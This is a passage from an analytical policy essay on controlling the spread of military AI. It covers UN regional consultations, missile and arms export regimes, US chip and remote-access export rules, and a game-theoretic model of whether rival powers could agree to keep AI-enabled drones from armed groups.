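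### Five consultations in 2025

Regional meetings fill part of that gap. In 2025 the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, facilitated five of them for Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands, ahead of a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026. Afina attended all five and summarised them in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*. Participants came from governments, industry, universities, civil society and regional organisations. Canada and the United States joined the European meeting, and Mexico joined the Latin American one.

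| Region | Place and date | What stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | Seoul, 20–21 May | Cooperation between defence ministers in Southeast Asia, who had issued a joint statement on AI |
| Europe and North America | Geneva and online, 5 June | Demand for rapid production of military AI, partly because of the war in Ukraine |
| West Asia and the Middle East | Islamabad, 17–18 June | The effect of AI on nuclear risk |
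| Africa | Nairobi, 27–28 August | The spread of AI to armed groups |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | New York and online, 8–9 December | Risks ahead of opportunities, and organised crime |

Participants in every region called the spread of AI to armed groups, gangs and insurgents a major concern, and some saw civil wars as a greater threat to their security than wars between states. African governments gave the subject the most attention. Participants also reported that such groups already use AI for logistics, financing, disinformation and some combat-related work. The disinformation claim fits the fabricated images that Iranian-backed groups circulated in 2023, but the combat claim is harder to accept without captured equipment.

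The emphasis on nuclear risk in Islamabad was understandable. India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, had exchanged missile and drone attacks in May, and Israel had attacked Iran four days before the meeting opened. Participants saw the danger as coming mainly from states, and worried that AI could speed up a conventional conflict until someone considered using nuclear weapons.

Several Latin American participants noted that their region has no wars between states, so their armed forces spend much of their time on jobs such as disaster relief and building airports. The organisers widened the meeting's scope to include policing, border security and organised crime.

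Governments in the same region also disagreed with one another. In Latin America and the Caribbean, a number of states welcomed AI for logistics or peacekeeping but objected to treating greater lethality as an opportunity. Most governments at the Islamabad meeting wanted policy to centre on human responsibility, but there, as elsewhere, they had not agreed on what that should mean. Across the consultations, some participants saw a connection between military AI and the talks on autonomous weapons, while others strongly opposed mixing the two subjects. A region can contain suppliers as well as victims, as the Middle East does with Iran and the Emirates.

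### Buying dependence

Most of the states that UNIDIR consulted expected to buy military AI from abroad. They worried that imported systems would not suit local conditions, and that they lacked the staff to buy them responsibly. A recognition model trained mostly on European roads, for instance, might mistake a pickup crowded with market traders for a militia's. To correct the model, the buyer would need its own images, engineers who could retrain it, and the supplier's permission. Participants therefore wanted sellers to pass on knowledge during and after a sale, and some also asked for technology transfer.

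At the UN's informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva on 16 June 2026, Irma Argüello of the NPSGlobal Foundation warned that a state may believe it is acquiring a capability when it is "importing dependency" (*Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, 2026). Four days earlier, Washington had banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5.

Argüello wants buyers of military AI to check what the supplier's home government can require the supplier to do, who can update the software remotely, whose cloud it runs on, and whether the buyer can audit the system or end the contract. In the nuclear trade, the supplier does most of the checking, to make sure the buyer won't divert material to a bomb, and she wants buyers of military AI to be just as careful.

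Argüello's advice also adds to the fear of refusal. She thinks international cooperation should first help states evaluate and supervise AI systems, and only then make it easier for them to get sensitive capabilities. This is sensible, because an army that cannot test a targeting system probably should not have one. But a government already worried about refusal may see this as a condition that the United States and China never had to meet, with the leading states deciding when it has been met.

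### Would AI repeat the nuclear divide?

Many people expect an agreement on military AI to work like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with the states that now lead in AI denying the technology to others while continuing to arm themselves. The treaty let five powers keep their nuclear weapons, and developing countries have long complained that suppliers also withhold civilian nuclear technology.

Some evidence supports these fears. Argüello notes that a small number of states and companies control the most advanced AI and the infrastructure and supply chains behind it. In *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, Pearson sees little sign that the United States or China would give up an advantage for the sake of caution. If the strongest powers refuse common limits, she expects power to shape the rules more than principle does.

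One objection to modelling AI controls on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is that AI has no equivalent of weapons-grade uranium. Few states could make the uranium, so the treaty could recognise as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested a nuclear device before 1967. A cut-off date for AI would soon be meaningless, because the leading models change every few months and a ministry can use the same model to translate letters and find software flaws. Most states that renounced nuclear weapons had never had them, whereas an equivalent ban on AI would require them to give up tools that their officials and farmers already use.

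This reply seems right about a legal divide but too optimistic about a practical one. Estimates put open models about four to ten months behind the best closed ones. A ten-month-old model is probably good enough against a militia, but even a four-month lag could matter a lot against a great power's cyber units, which might find flaws that the defenders' tools miss. This moving gap therefore hurts a state that fears coercion much more than one that fears insurgents.

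Other military advantages spread more slowly than AI models. Pearson points to the American and Israeli strike that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in February 2026, which reportedly used high-resolution intelligence and real-time analysis of his location. It is unclear how much AI contributed. But a less advanced state that downloaded an equally good model would still lack the satellites, sensors and aircraft needed for such a strike.

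A legal divide could still develop if leading governments decided which foreigners may use the best models, as Washington did with Fable 5, or agreed on a list of approved holders. States without AI would then get a worse bargain than states without nuclear weapons did. A country that gave up the bomb could at least expect its neighbours to do the same, but insurgents across the border would not promise to give up AI target recognition in return.

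### Why negotiate, and where

A treaty can at least bind the governments that arm insurgents, so CARICOM's request for one that deals with the diversion of weapons to criminals and terrorists makes sense. The Belén demand for human control also makes sense if the main fear is an attack by another state. A small state's own weapons have little chance of deterring a great power, but a rule that many countries support might at least make attacking more politically damaging.

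Small states also have reason to expect suppliers to write rules with or without them. In a treaty negotiation, a buyer can ask for guaranteed access to civilian technology, a definition of an "undue" restriction, and assistance. In its first resolution on military AI, in December 2024, the General Assembly resolved to bridge the divides between countries, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. Such promises may not produce much money, though, and some participants in the UNIDIR consultations wondered who would run training programmes while rich countries were cutting aid.

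Some governments don't want a treaty. In 2024 several told the UN secretary-general that existing law was sufficient. India, which has a large army and an arms industry to protect, has argued that a binding instrument would be premature.

States that want a treaty disagree about where to negotiate it. The usual forum for autonomous weapons is the CCW, in Geneva. In their 2024 replies, several states defended it because the countries with the most advanced weapons take part and because, in their view, it balances humanitarian concerns against self-defence. Some also warned that parallel talks could divide the effort. But one powerful member can block a text in the CCW, and some Caribbean states are not members, as Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* notes.

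The Caribbean declaration encouraged governments to discuss autonomous weapons in the General Assembly and "other inclusive multilateral forums", according to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference*. Every UN member has a vote in the Assembly, and none has a veto. The Assembly also suits Caribbean concerns better than the CCW, which regulates weapons in armed conflict, a category that excludes most gang violence.

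Many of the states that UNIDIR consulted preferred the UN to summits held outside it. According to SIPRI, talks on autonomous weapons expanded from Geneva to New York in 2025. HCSS, a Dutch research centre, reports that an international commission on military AI has since recommended a permanent dialogue open to all states.

The Assembly's members could adopt a treaty over the objections of the countries that make the most advanced weapons, but those countries could then refuse to join. Such a treaty might still help a Caribbean government that wants its neighbours and the smaller arms suppliers to control what they sell. It would do much less for a government that mainly fears an attack by one of the countries that stayed out.

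## Controls that suppliers impose without the agreement of those denied

Supplier controls require neither the consent of the states they target nor inspectors on their territory, so a small state can't ask for something in return as it could in a treaty negotiation. A single government can bring a control into force within weeks by requiring a licence for each export and refusing the applications it objects to.

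A government that is refused a missile engine, however, has not promised to go without one. Its position differs from that of a country that renounced nuclear weapons, which breaks a pledge if it builds a secret enrichment plant. The refused government may build the engine itself, buy one from a country outside the arrangement, or pay a front company to lie on a form. It is also free to sell whatever it learns to make. Supplier controls therefore last only as long as the suppliers have something that nobody else will sell. This was fairly true of long-range missiles in the 1980s but is much less true of drones.

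### Drones that count as missiles

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) began with seven governments and now has 35 members, including Russia and Turkey but not China. Members apply its shared guidelines, which do not have the force of a treaty, through their own export laws. They mainly want to stop the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but under the guidelines they also weigh the risk that an item will reach terrorists.

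Members apply "a strong presumption to deny" to exports of Category I items, which include any rocket or drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Rockets and drones with the same range but a smaller payload fall into Category II, and governments decide on them case by case. The large American MQ-9 Reaper is in Category I. Iran's Shahed flies much further than 300 kilometres but carries a small warhead, so it is in Category II, and the farmer's quadcopter is in neither.

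MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) makes one odd exception for small drones. It also lists drones with a spraying system that holds more than 20 litres if they can navigate on their own or fly beyond their operator's sight, presumably because someone could use one to spread a chemical or biological agent. The list therefore covers a large crop-sprayer but not a quadcopter that recognises trucks and drops grenades on them.

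The annex covers software, including programs "specially designed or modified" to coordinate several subsystems of a listed drone. A model that uses images from a Shahed's camera to steer the drone towards a target might qualify, since the camera and the flight controls are separate subsystems. The same model in a quadcopter would not, because the quadcopter isn't listed. General-purpose software is also exempt if it is in the public domain, meaning that anyone may pass it on, even if it is copyrighted, so most open-weight models would probably be exempt. The annex mentions "models" as a form of technical data, alongside blueprints and diagrams, but its drafters almost certainly didn't mean neural networks.

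Members have also loosened the rules for themselves. In 2020 the first Trump administration began treating some Category I drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II, and the Biden administration kept the change, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. In September 2025 the State Department went further, announcing that it would review drone exports the way it reviews sales of fighter aircraft, which the MTCR doesn't cover because they have pilots. Reuters (2025) reported that this opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers.

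An American official said the United States wanted to be the leading supplier of drones "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China" (Kuramitsu, 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). The Washington Institute (2025) supported the reinterpretation but noted that there were still no clear principles on which drones could go to whom. The United States did not have to ask the other 34 MTCR members, because the guidelines leave every transfer to the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the exporting government.

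The United States has loosened licensing of smaller drones for much the same reason. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, let companies export commercial drones that fly for less than an hour to most members of another supplier group, the Wassenaar Arrangement, without a licence (KPMG, 2026). It eased drone controls again in August, partly because buyers could already get similar machines elsewhere (Steptoe, 2026). This is a reasonable response to competition, but each new supplier outside the group gives those inside it a reason to sell more.

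### Wassenaar and the Arms Trade Treaty

The Wassenaar Arrangement covers far more goods than the MTCR. Its 42 members have agreed since 1996 on one list of weapons and another of dual-use goods, and each decides for itself whether to grant a licence. They change the lists by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block a new entry aimed at its own armed forces. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, some other members have adopted matching national controls outside the arrangement. China is not a member and has no duty to follow the lists.

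Wassenaar's weapons list covers software specially designed for military equipment, such as a targeting program for a missile battery. It does not cover a civilian vision model, though it plausibly would cover a version retrained on pictures of armoured vehicles. As with the MTCR, software in the public domain is exempt, so a hobbyist might not need a licence to post the retrained model online, where a foreign army could download it, although a contractor would need one to email the same file to that army.

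The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 is closer to a negotiated limit, because importing states helped to write it. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the text, so its supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. The exporting government still decides whether to allow a transfer, but it must refuse any that would break a UN arms embargo, and must consider whether the buyer could use the weapons for terrorism or serious violations of humanitarian law. India criticised the treaty for not banning supplies to non-state armed groups outright.

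The treaty applies to eight categories of conventional arms, from battle tanks to rifles, and to their ammunition and parts. Many members count large armed drones as combat aircraft. Software doesn't appear in the text. A government could perhaps treat a missile's guidance program as one of its parts, but a trained model sent on its own would be hard to fit into any of the eight categories.

Several major exporters have stayed out of the treaty, and none of the three arrangements includes the United States, Russia and China together.

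| Country | MTCR | Wassenaar | Arms Trade Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Member | Member | Signed in 2013, told the UN in 2019 it would not join |
| Russia | Member | Member | Never signed |
| China | Outside | Outside | Joined in 2020 |
| Turkey | Member | Member | Signed, not ratified |
| Israel | Outside | Outside | Signed, not ratified |
| Iran | Outside | Outside | Voted against it |

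Membership does not guarantee restraint either. Ukraine accuses Russia, an MTCR member, of sharing jet drone technology with North Korea. UN sanctions already forbid such transfers, so adding the technology to a supplier control list would achieve little.

### From chips to model weights

The existing arrangements barely cover AI, so Washington has controlled it mostly alone, mainly by restricting exports of the advanced chips that developers use for training. A few companies make these chips, and export officials can count them, at least in principle.

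In October 2022 BIS restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips and the equipment for making them. BIS (2023) said the aim was to keep China from getting technology to modernise its military in ways that threaten the United States and its allies. The limit depended on a chip's processing power and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker, responded with the H800, which had the processing power of its flagship H100 but slower connections to other chips.

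BIS closed that gap a year later by replacing connection speed with performance density, which relates a chip's processing power to its size. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes how it also extended licensing to 43 countries to stop traders from sending chips on to China. By then, Chinese companies had been able to buy H800s for about a year.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the much broader AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted all countries into three tiers. Close allies faced the fewest restrictions and countries under a US arms embargo faced the most. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion among chip and policy analysts that month, gives some of the reasons for the rule. Malaysia alone had been adding about three gigawatts of data centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of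 2024, and much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

The rule also brought model weights under export control for the first time. It covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and exempted any model whose developer had published the weights. Training a small vision model that recognises vehicles takes very roughly 10^19 calculations, ten million times fewer. The control would therefore have applied to a company exporting its best chatbot, but not to the kind of model that an armed group is most likely to put on a drone.

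Industry and several allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed most of it in November 2026, including the entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). American embargoes on Iran and North Korea still cover nearly everything, including model weights. The US government can also restrict who uses a closed model, as it did with Fable 5 in June 2026, but it no longer has a general licensing rule for exporting weights.

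### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them. A company in Shanghai could pay a data centre in Malaysia to run its programs on American chips, without any chip crossing China's border. BIS (2026) issued a rule in November 2026 to stop this "remote access", and it took effect on the 19th.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than about 750 H100 chips' worth of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS sets the limit as a score of 12 million. A chip's score is the number of trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000.

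According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the limit applies to all such customers of a data centre together, and to several centres together if they share work as one system. Centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence. A centre may exceed it if it provides the computing only for systems that recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops.

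The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that traders there will pass them on. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if their supplier reports the shipments each month. So an American company can equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can, which will not reassure governments that already worry about depending on foreign suppliers.

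The rule is aimed at China, but the list of embargoed countries has 22 names, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names Iran and North Korea among them, but also Haiti, Cambodia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The United States drew up this list itself and included China, which is not on the UN's list.

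It is unclear whether BIS has the legal power to do all this. WilmerHale says BIS used to advise that selling computing power was not an export, because the seller sends the customer no goods, software or technology. BIS had also backed a bill to give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS now argues that its 2023 rule had restricted some of these rentals all along, which surprised the companies that had built data centres assuming it did not.

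The rule does little about armed groups. At one byte per parameter, the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 fits in the memory of a single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, so a data centre could run more than 90 copies for Chinese customers without a licence. An intelligence service or a well-funded militia that wanted one copy would be far below the limit, even if BIS knew who the customer was.

### Have the chip controls worked?

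Smuggling is the best-documented failure of these controls. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China and other restricted places. At about $30,000 a chip, that would be more than 5,000 chips. Earlier that year Singapore charged three men with lying to server suppliers about who would use the machines. Outsiders know little about the scale of the trade. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure.

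Renting chips was probably more important, since a company could do it openly. According to National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as demand in China fell. The controls seem to have moved much of the demand to other countries. But renting chips is less secure than owning them, and the new rule shows that Washington can try to cut off a renter's access later.

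The best evidence that the controls hurt comes from a Chinese developer. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. But at the end of that year DeepSeek published a very capable model, V3, and reported training it on 2,048 H800s in about two months. With 750 chips, the new limit for rented computing, the same training would take about five months if the time rises in proportion. That would slow a developer down, but it would not put a model like V3 out of reach.

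It is harder to say how much the controls have delayed Chinese companies. A shortage of chips may explain some of the four-to-ten-month gap between Chinese open models and the best American ones, but American companies also started earlier and have spent more. Distillation may have narrowed the gap. Any figure for the delay is a guess, because no one can observe how Chinese companies would have done with unrestricted access to chips. It seems clear that any such delay affects the companies that train models, not the people who download them afterwards.

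Chinese chips are a partial substitute. In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than Chinese companies wanted. He had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and production may have grown since. Chinese experts quoted in the state-run Global Times (*Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*) insist that the latest restrictions will not curb the country's progress in AI. If Huawei eventually makes enough chips to export, American officials could end up arguing about chips, as they already do about drones, that refusing a customer only sends it to China.

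The United States has not applied the controls consistently enough for a fair test of whether they work. On the day the Justice Department announced the smuggling case, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, one of the chips in that case, to approved customers in China if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds.

### Refusing China while asking for its help

The United States defends the controls by arguing that a chip sold to a Chinese company may end up helping the Chinese army, and that nobody outside China can check. The army's researchers built ChatBIT from a civilian American AI model, so they could presumably use a civilian company's computing too. A supplier control suits this problem because it doesn't depend on trusting the buyer. Chips also can't be copied like software, so refusing to sell them may keep them from the buyer for a while.

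China's foreign ministry calls the November rule "economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that the United States applies its law to dealings outside its territory. The second term is a fair description of the rule's reach. A Malaysian data centre may need American permission to serve a Chinese customer, although neither is American, and chips it installed years ago can come under the rule if it changes how it uses them.

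Beijing also accuses Washington of stretching the idea of national security, and Washington's conduct gives the accusation some support. In November 2025 Washington suspended another export control for a year as part of trade negotiations with China, according to K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025). The control covered companies at least half-owned by firms on Washington's restricted lists. Washington would be unlikely to suspend it in a trade deal if it considered the control essential to its security. But China uses supplier controls too. It banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals with military uses, and then suspended the ban as part of the trade truce, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports.

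The United States cannot keep military AI from armed groups by refusing China chips, because much of what those groups could use is already Chinese. China makes most of the world's small civilian drones, and its companies publish many of the best open-weight models. Only the Chinese government can require Z.ai to keep its weights private or drone makers to check their customers. It showed some willingness to restrict drones in 2023, when it introduced export licences for certain drones and parts and banned the export of any civilian drone for military use. The ban is hard to enforce, though, because buyers can falsely claim a civilian use such as farming.

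Washington therefore wants China's help in denying AI to others even as it restricts China's own access. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule and said it went against what the two countries' presidents had agreed, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Days after the rule, the presidents met in Shenzhen and, by China's account, promised more cooperation on AI.

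Washington can reasonably want both to deny China advanced chips and to have Beijing restrict the release of Chinese AI models. During the Cold War the United States and its allies refused to sell the Soviet Union advanced computers, yet Washington and Moscow worked together to restrict nuclear exports to other countries. The technology the Americans withheld from Moscow was mostly different from what both governments withheld from everyone else, and the Soviet government had its own reasons to fear new nuclear powers. With AI the two overlap, since Chinese companies need the chips Washington denies them to train the models it would like them not to publish. Open release also helps those companies win users abroad, which matters more while they are short of chips to serve customers directly. Beijing could reasonably ask for looser chip controls in exchange for restricting its companies, and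 Washington would then have to decide whether keeping a model from a militia is worth giving its main rival more computing power.

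## When rival powers could agree to limit the spread

The United States can refuse to sell chips to China on its own, but it would need an agreement with China to keep Chinese models and drones from a militia. People who think such an agreement is possible usually argue that both rivals lose when a third party gets a dangerous weapon, as the United States and the Soviet Union came to believe about nuclear weapons.

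An agreement between rival powers to limit the spread of a weapon depends on four conditions. The spread must hurt both rivals, they must be able to define what should not spread, and each must be able to check that the other complies. The people they refuse must also have no easy substitute source, or the pact would burden its members and protect nobody. Nuclear weapons met these conditions well enough for a treaty. Military AI falls short on all four, though by much less for some uses than for others.

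### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The superpowers were slow to recognize their common interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. In the 1950s they gave up nuclear secrecy and shared the technology with allies such as France and China, according to the Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019). Soon afterwards they worked together to create the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which uses accounting and inspections to check that civilian nuclear material is not used in bombs.

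In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, expected that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973, and that many others would follow as the cost fell, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. Four of the eight (China, India, Israel and South Africa) eventually built them. Serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was ready three years later.

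Under Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever", and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire one. Under Article II, the other members promise not to receive such weapons, make them, or seek help in making them. "Any recipient" covers a terrorist group, but the ban on assistance mentions only states, because the negotiators were thinking about countries such as West Germany.

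*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) explains the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty with a game-theoretic model that combines two older views of it, as a grand bargain that most states joined willingly and as a cartel that the superpowers imposed. Coe and Vaynman argue that the treaty had to be both. Some states would comply only under joint pressure from the superpowers, and the superpowers could sustain that pressure only because most states complied without it. The superpowers colluded partly to share the burden of enforcement, but also so that neither could exploit the other's restraint. They had learned from early cases of proliferation how much a new nuclear power could upset an alliance.

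The historian Leopoldo Nuti, a reviewer in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017), gives more weight to Soviet worries about West Germany and to the rough equality of the two arsenals, which pushed both sides to accept the status quo. If he is right, a government that still hopes to win the AI race has less reason to settle than Washington did in 1968. Coe and Vaynman's account is more encouraging for AI, because a power could be well ahead and still fear what its allies might do with a new weapon. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that growing competition among the United States, China and Russia is eroding the cooperation that supported the nuclear regime.

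The first difference between the spread of nuclear weapons and the spread of military AI to armed groups is who receives them. Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* describes proliferation as many local rivalries, in each of which both neighbours would be better off without the weapon but neither wants to be the only one without it. He shows how superpowers can influence such rivals with a mix of threats and bribes. An insurgent group has no such neighbour to reassure and takes no part in treaty negotiations. An agreement about armed groups would therefore include a promise by suppliers not to transfer the technology, as in Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but no promise by recipients not to acquire it, as in Article II.

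Michael Horowitz, who devised adoption-capacity theory, also rejects the nuclear model for AI. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he and Lauren Kahn call the nuclear regime an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. They also argue that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and that even an old, crude bomb changes how other countries treat its owner. AI's military value rises gradually with performance, so negotiators would have to agree on what level of performance is too high.

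The 1968 treaty also did not stop the superpowers from arming each other's enemies. It opened for signature while Soviet-supplied weapons were killing Americans in Vietnam. In 1977 and 1978 the two governments discussed limits on conventional arms sales, but the talks collapsed, partly over which regions they could discuss. Supplying drones to a friendly militia looks much more like selling conventional arms than like spreading nuclear weapons.

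### Resolution 1540

Security Council Resolution 1540 is closer to the problem of armed groups. In February 2004 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, confessed on television to passing nuclear technology to other countries. His network showed that private suppliers could do much of what states had promised not to do. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously that April under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which makes it binding on all UN members.

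UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires states not to support non-state actors who try to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means of delivering them. States must also pass and enforce laws against such attempts, and account for, secure and control the export of related materials. The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or body not acting under the lawful authority of any state. Its definition of means of delivery includes "unmanned systems" specially designed to carry these weapons. That would cover a drone built to spray nerve agent but not a quadcopter that drops grenades, however good its target recognition.

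Several things made UN Security Council Resolution 1540 easy to negotiate. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, no permanent member of the Council saw any advantage in terrorists having a nerve agent. The resolution did not limit any state's arsenal, and it stated that rights and duties under existing treaties were unchanged. Its drafters dropped language about intercepting ships, which China opposed. Governments report to a committee that has no inspectors, and some took years to send their first report. The non-state actors it targets had no say in the negotiations. Some governments outside the Council did object that fifteen members were writing law for everyone else.

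Resolution 1540 also covers dual-use goods, since many chemicals on control lists have ordinary industrial uses, so AI's civilian uses do not rule out a similar resolution. The bigger difference is political, because hardly any government gives its proxies nerve gas, but several give them drones. A resolution covering AI target recognition would ban transfers that at least one veto holder may want to make, or want its friends to make.

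### Two suppliers: an illustration

An example with invented numbers shows when a pact between two suppliers would make sense. Suppose that suppliers A and B are rivals, and each could send autonomous drones to a militia that fights the other's friends. Sending them gives the supplier a benefit *b* of 3 units, perhaps by gaining it influence or tying down an enemy. It also harms both suppliers. The sender bears *h₁* = 2 units of harm, because the militia may sell the drones or turn on its sponsor, and the rival bears *h₂* = 4. The table assumes that the harms from the two transfers add up.

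| | B refrains | B sends drones |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | A 0, B 0 | A −4, B +1 |
| **A sends drones** | A +1, B −4 | A −3, B −3 |

A and B each do better by sending the drones, whatever the other does, so both end up at −3 when they could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a pact could get them out of it.

A pact is both needed and worth having when *h₁* < *b* < *h₁* + *h₂*, as it is here, where 2 < 3 < 6. If *b* were below *h₁*, a supplier would not export its drones even without a pact. If *b* were above *h₁* + *h₂*, both suppliers would gain by exporting, so a pact would not be worth having.

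Now suppose 60 per cent of the harm would happen anyway, because the militias can buy similar drones and download similar software elsewhere. A transfer then adds only 40 per cent of the original harm, which is 0.8 to the supplier and 1.6 to its rival. If both send drones, each supplier gains 3 and suffers 2.4 in added harm, so it comes out 0.6 ahead and has no reason to sign the pact. With these numbers, the pact stops being worthwhile once half of the harm would happen anyway.

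Governments that want a pact may still be tempted to break it. In a simple model, the same choice comes up every year, each government values next year's results at 70 per cent of this year's, and the first discovered breach ends the pact for good. If there are no other sources of drones, a government that cheats gains 1 a year until its rival finds out, and then loses 3 a year. Cheating isn't worthwhile as long as the yearly chance of discovery is above one in seven, so the monitoring could be fairly poor. If other sources account for 40 per cent of the harm, a pact is still worth having, since each government gains 3.6 a year from it and gives up 3. But a government that cheats now gains 1.8 a year until it is discovered and loses only 0.6 a year afterwards. Cheating is worthwhile even if the rival always finds out within the year, so better monitoring can't save the pact.

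The example is crude. Real suppliers differ, and a government that never meant to arm a militia would gain from binding its rival while giving up nothing. The rival would therefore ask for something else in return. A sponsor may also benefit partly from the harm it does to its rival. Still, the example suggests that other sources of supply can defeat an agreement that would otherwise need only modest monitoring.

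Norms against arming militias could also affect a supplier's decision. Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, draws on nuclear history to argue that norms can slow proliferation once institutions support them. In the example, a strong norm would raise *h₁*, the loss a supplier suffers from its own transfer. If disgrace and lost trade pushed *h₁* from 2 to above 3, a supplier would hold back even without a pact. Maas thinks the nuclear lessons remain essential despite key differences, whereas Horowitz and Kahn think the comparison wastes effort. Maas seems to have the better case on norms, because they don't depend on scarce uranium. But a norm would do less to deter a sponsor already under sanctions, which has little reputation or trade left to lose.

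### Whom the spread would hurt

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness, meaning how cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising people think it is. Bullets that leave glass shards in the body are horrible because X-rays can't find the shards, and they add little military value because other bullets work as well. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones, but countries have kept them because they are much more useful. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control mostly succeeds with weapons that are not especially valuable. In a pact to limit spread, a weapon's value is what a government gains by letting someone else have it.

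By that test, keeping AI models that can attack power grids away from criminal gangs is a good subject for agreement between Washington and Beijing. A gang could hit either country, and neither government gains much by letting it have such a model. Russia has less at stake, since many ransomware gangs based there avoid Russian victims. The United States and China also both have reason to fear a mass attack on civilians by a group like the Islamic State.

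Rival powers may have less shared interest in keeping drones from a proxy. In 2024 the Houthis reportedly told China and Russia that their ships could pass safely, while American warships were shooting down Houthi missiles, so the harm from arming the Houthis fell very unevenly. Superintelligence Strategy (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that all nations have an interest in limiting what terrorists can do with AI. That is probably true of groups that every government calls terrorist, but the argument is much weaker for a group that one government calls terrorist and another calls an ally.

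Fear has helped produce agreements before. Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* credits fear of nuclear catastrophe with building public support for arms control. Fear of extremists getting AI weapons is already common, but the United States and China are abandoning initiatives that would limit AI in war, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

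### What exactly should not spread?

A ban on spreading "military AI" would be too vague to work. Lamberth and Scharre compare a ban on all AI in war to a promise by 19th-century governments not to industrialise. They note that those governments regulated particular uses of industrial technology, such as exploding bullets, and recommend regulating particular uses of AI too.

Negotiators would then have to choose which uses to cover. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction (2025)*, a research agenda, still lists as an open question which capabilities countries should agree are too dangerous to spread. A pact might cover autonomous weapons that attack people, since armies can do without them in most fighting. It might also cover general-purpose models that can carry out an entire cyberattack. Each would need its own test, because the first is a weapon containing software and the second is a civilian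 product.

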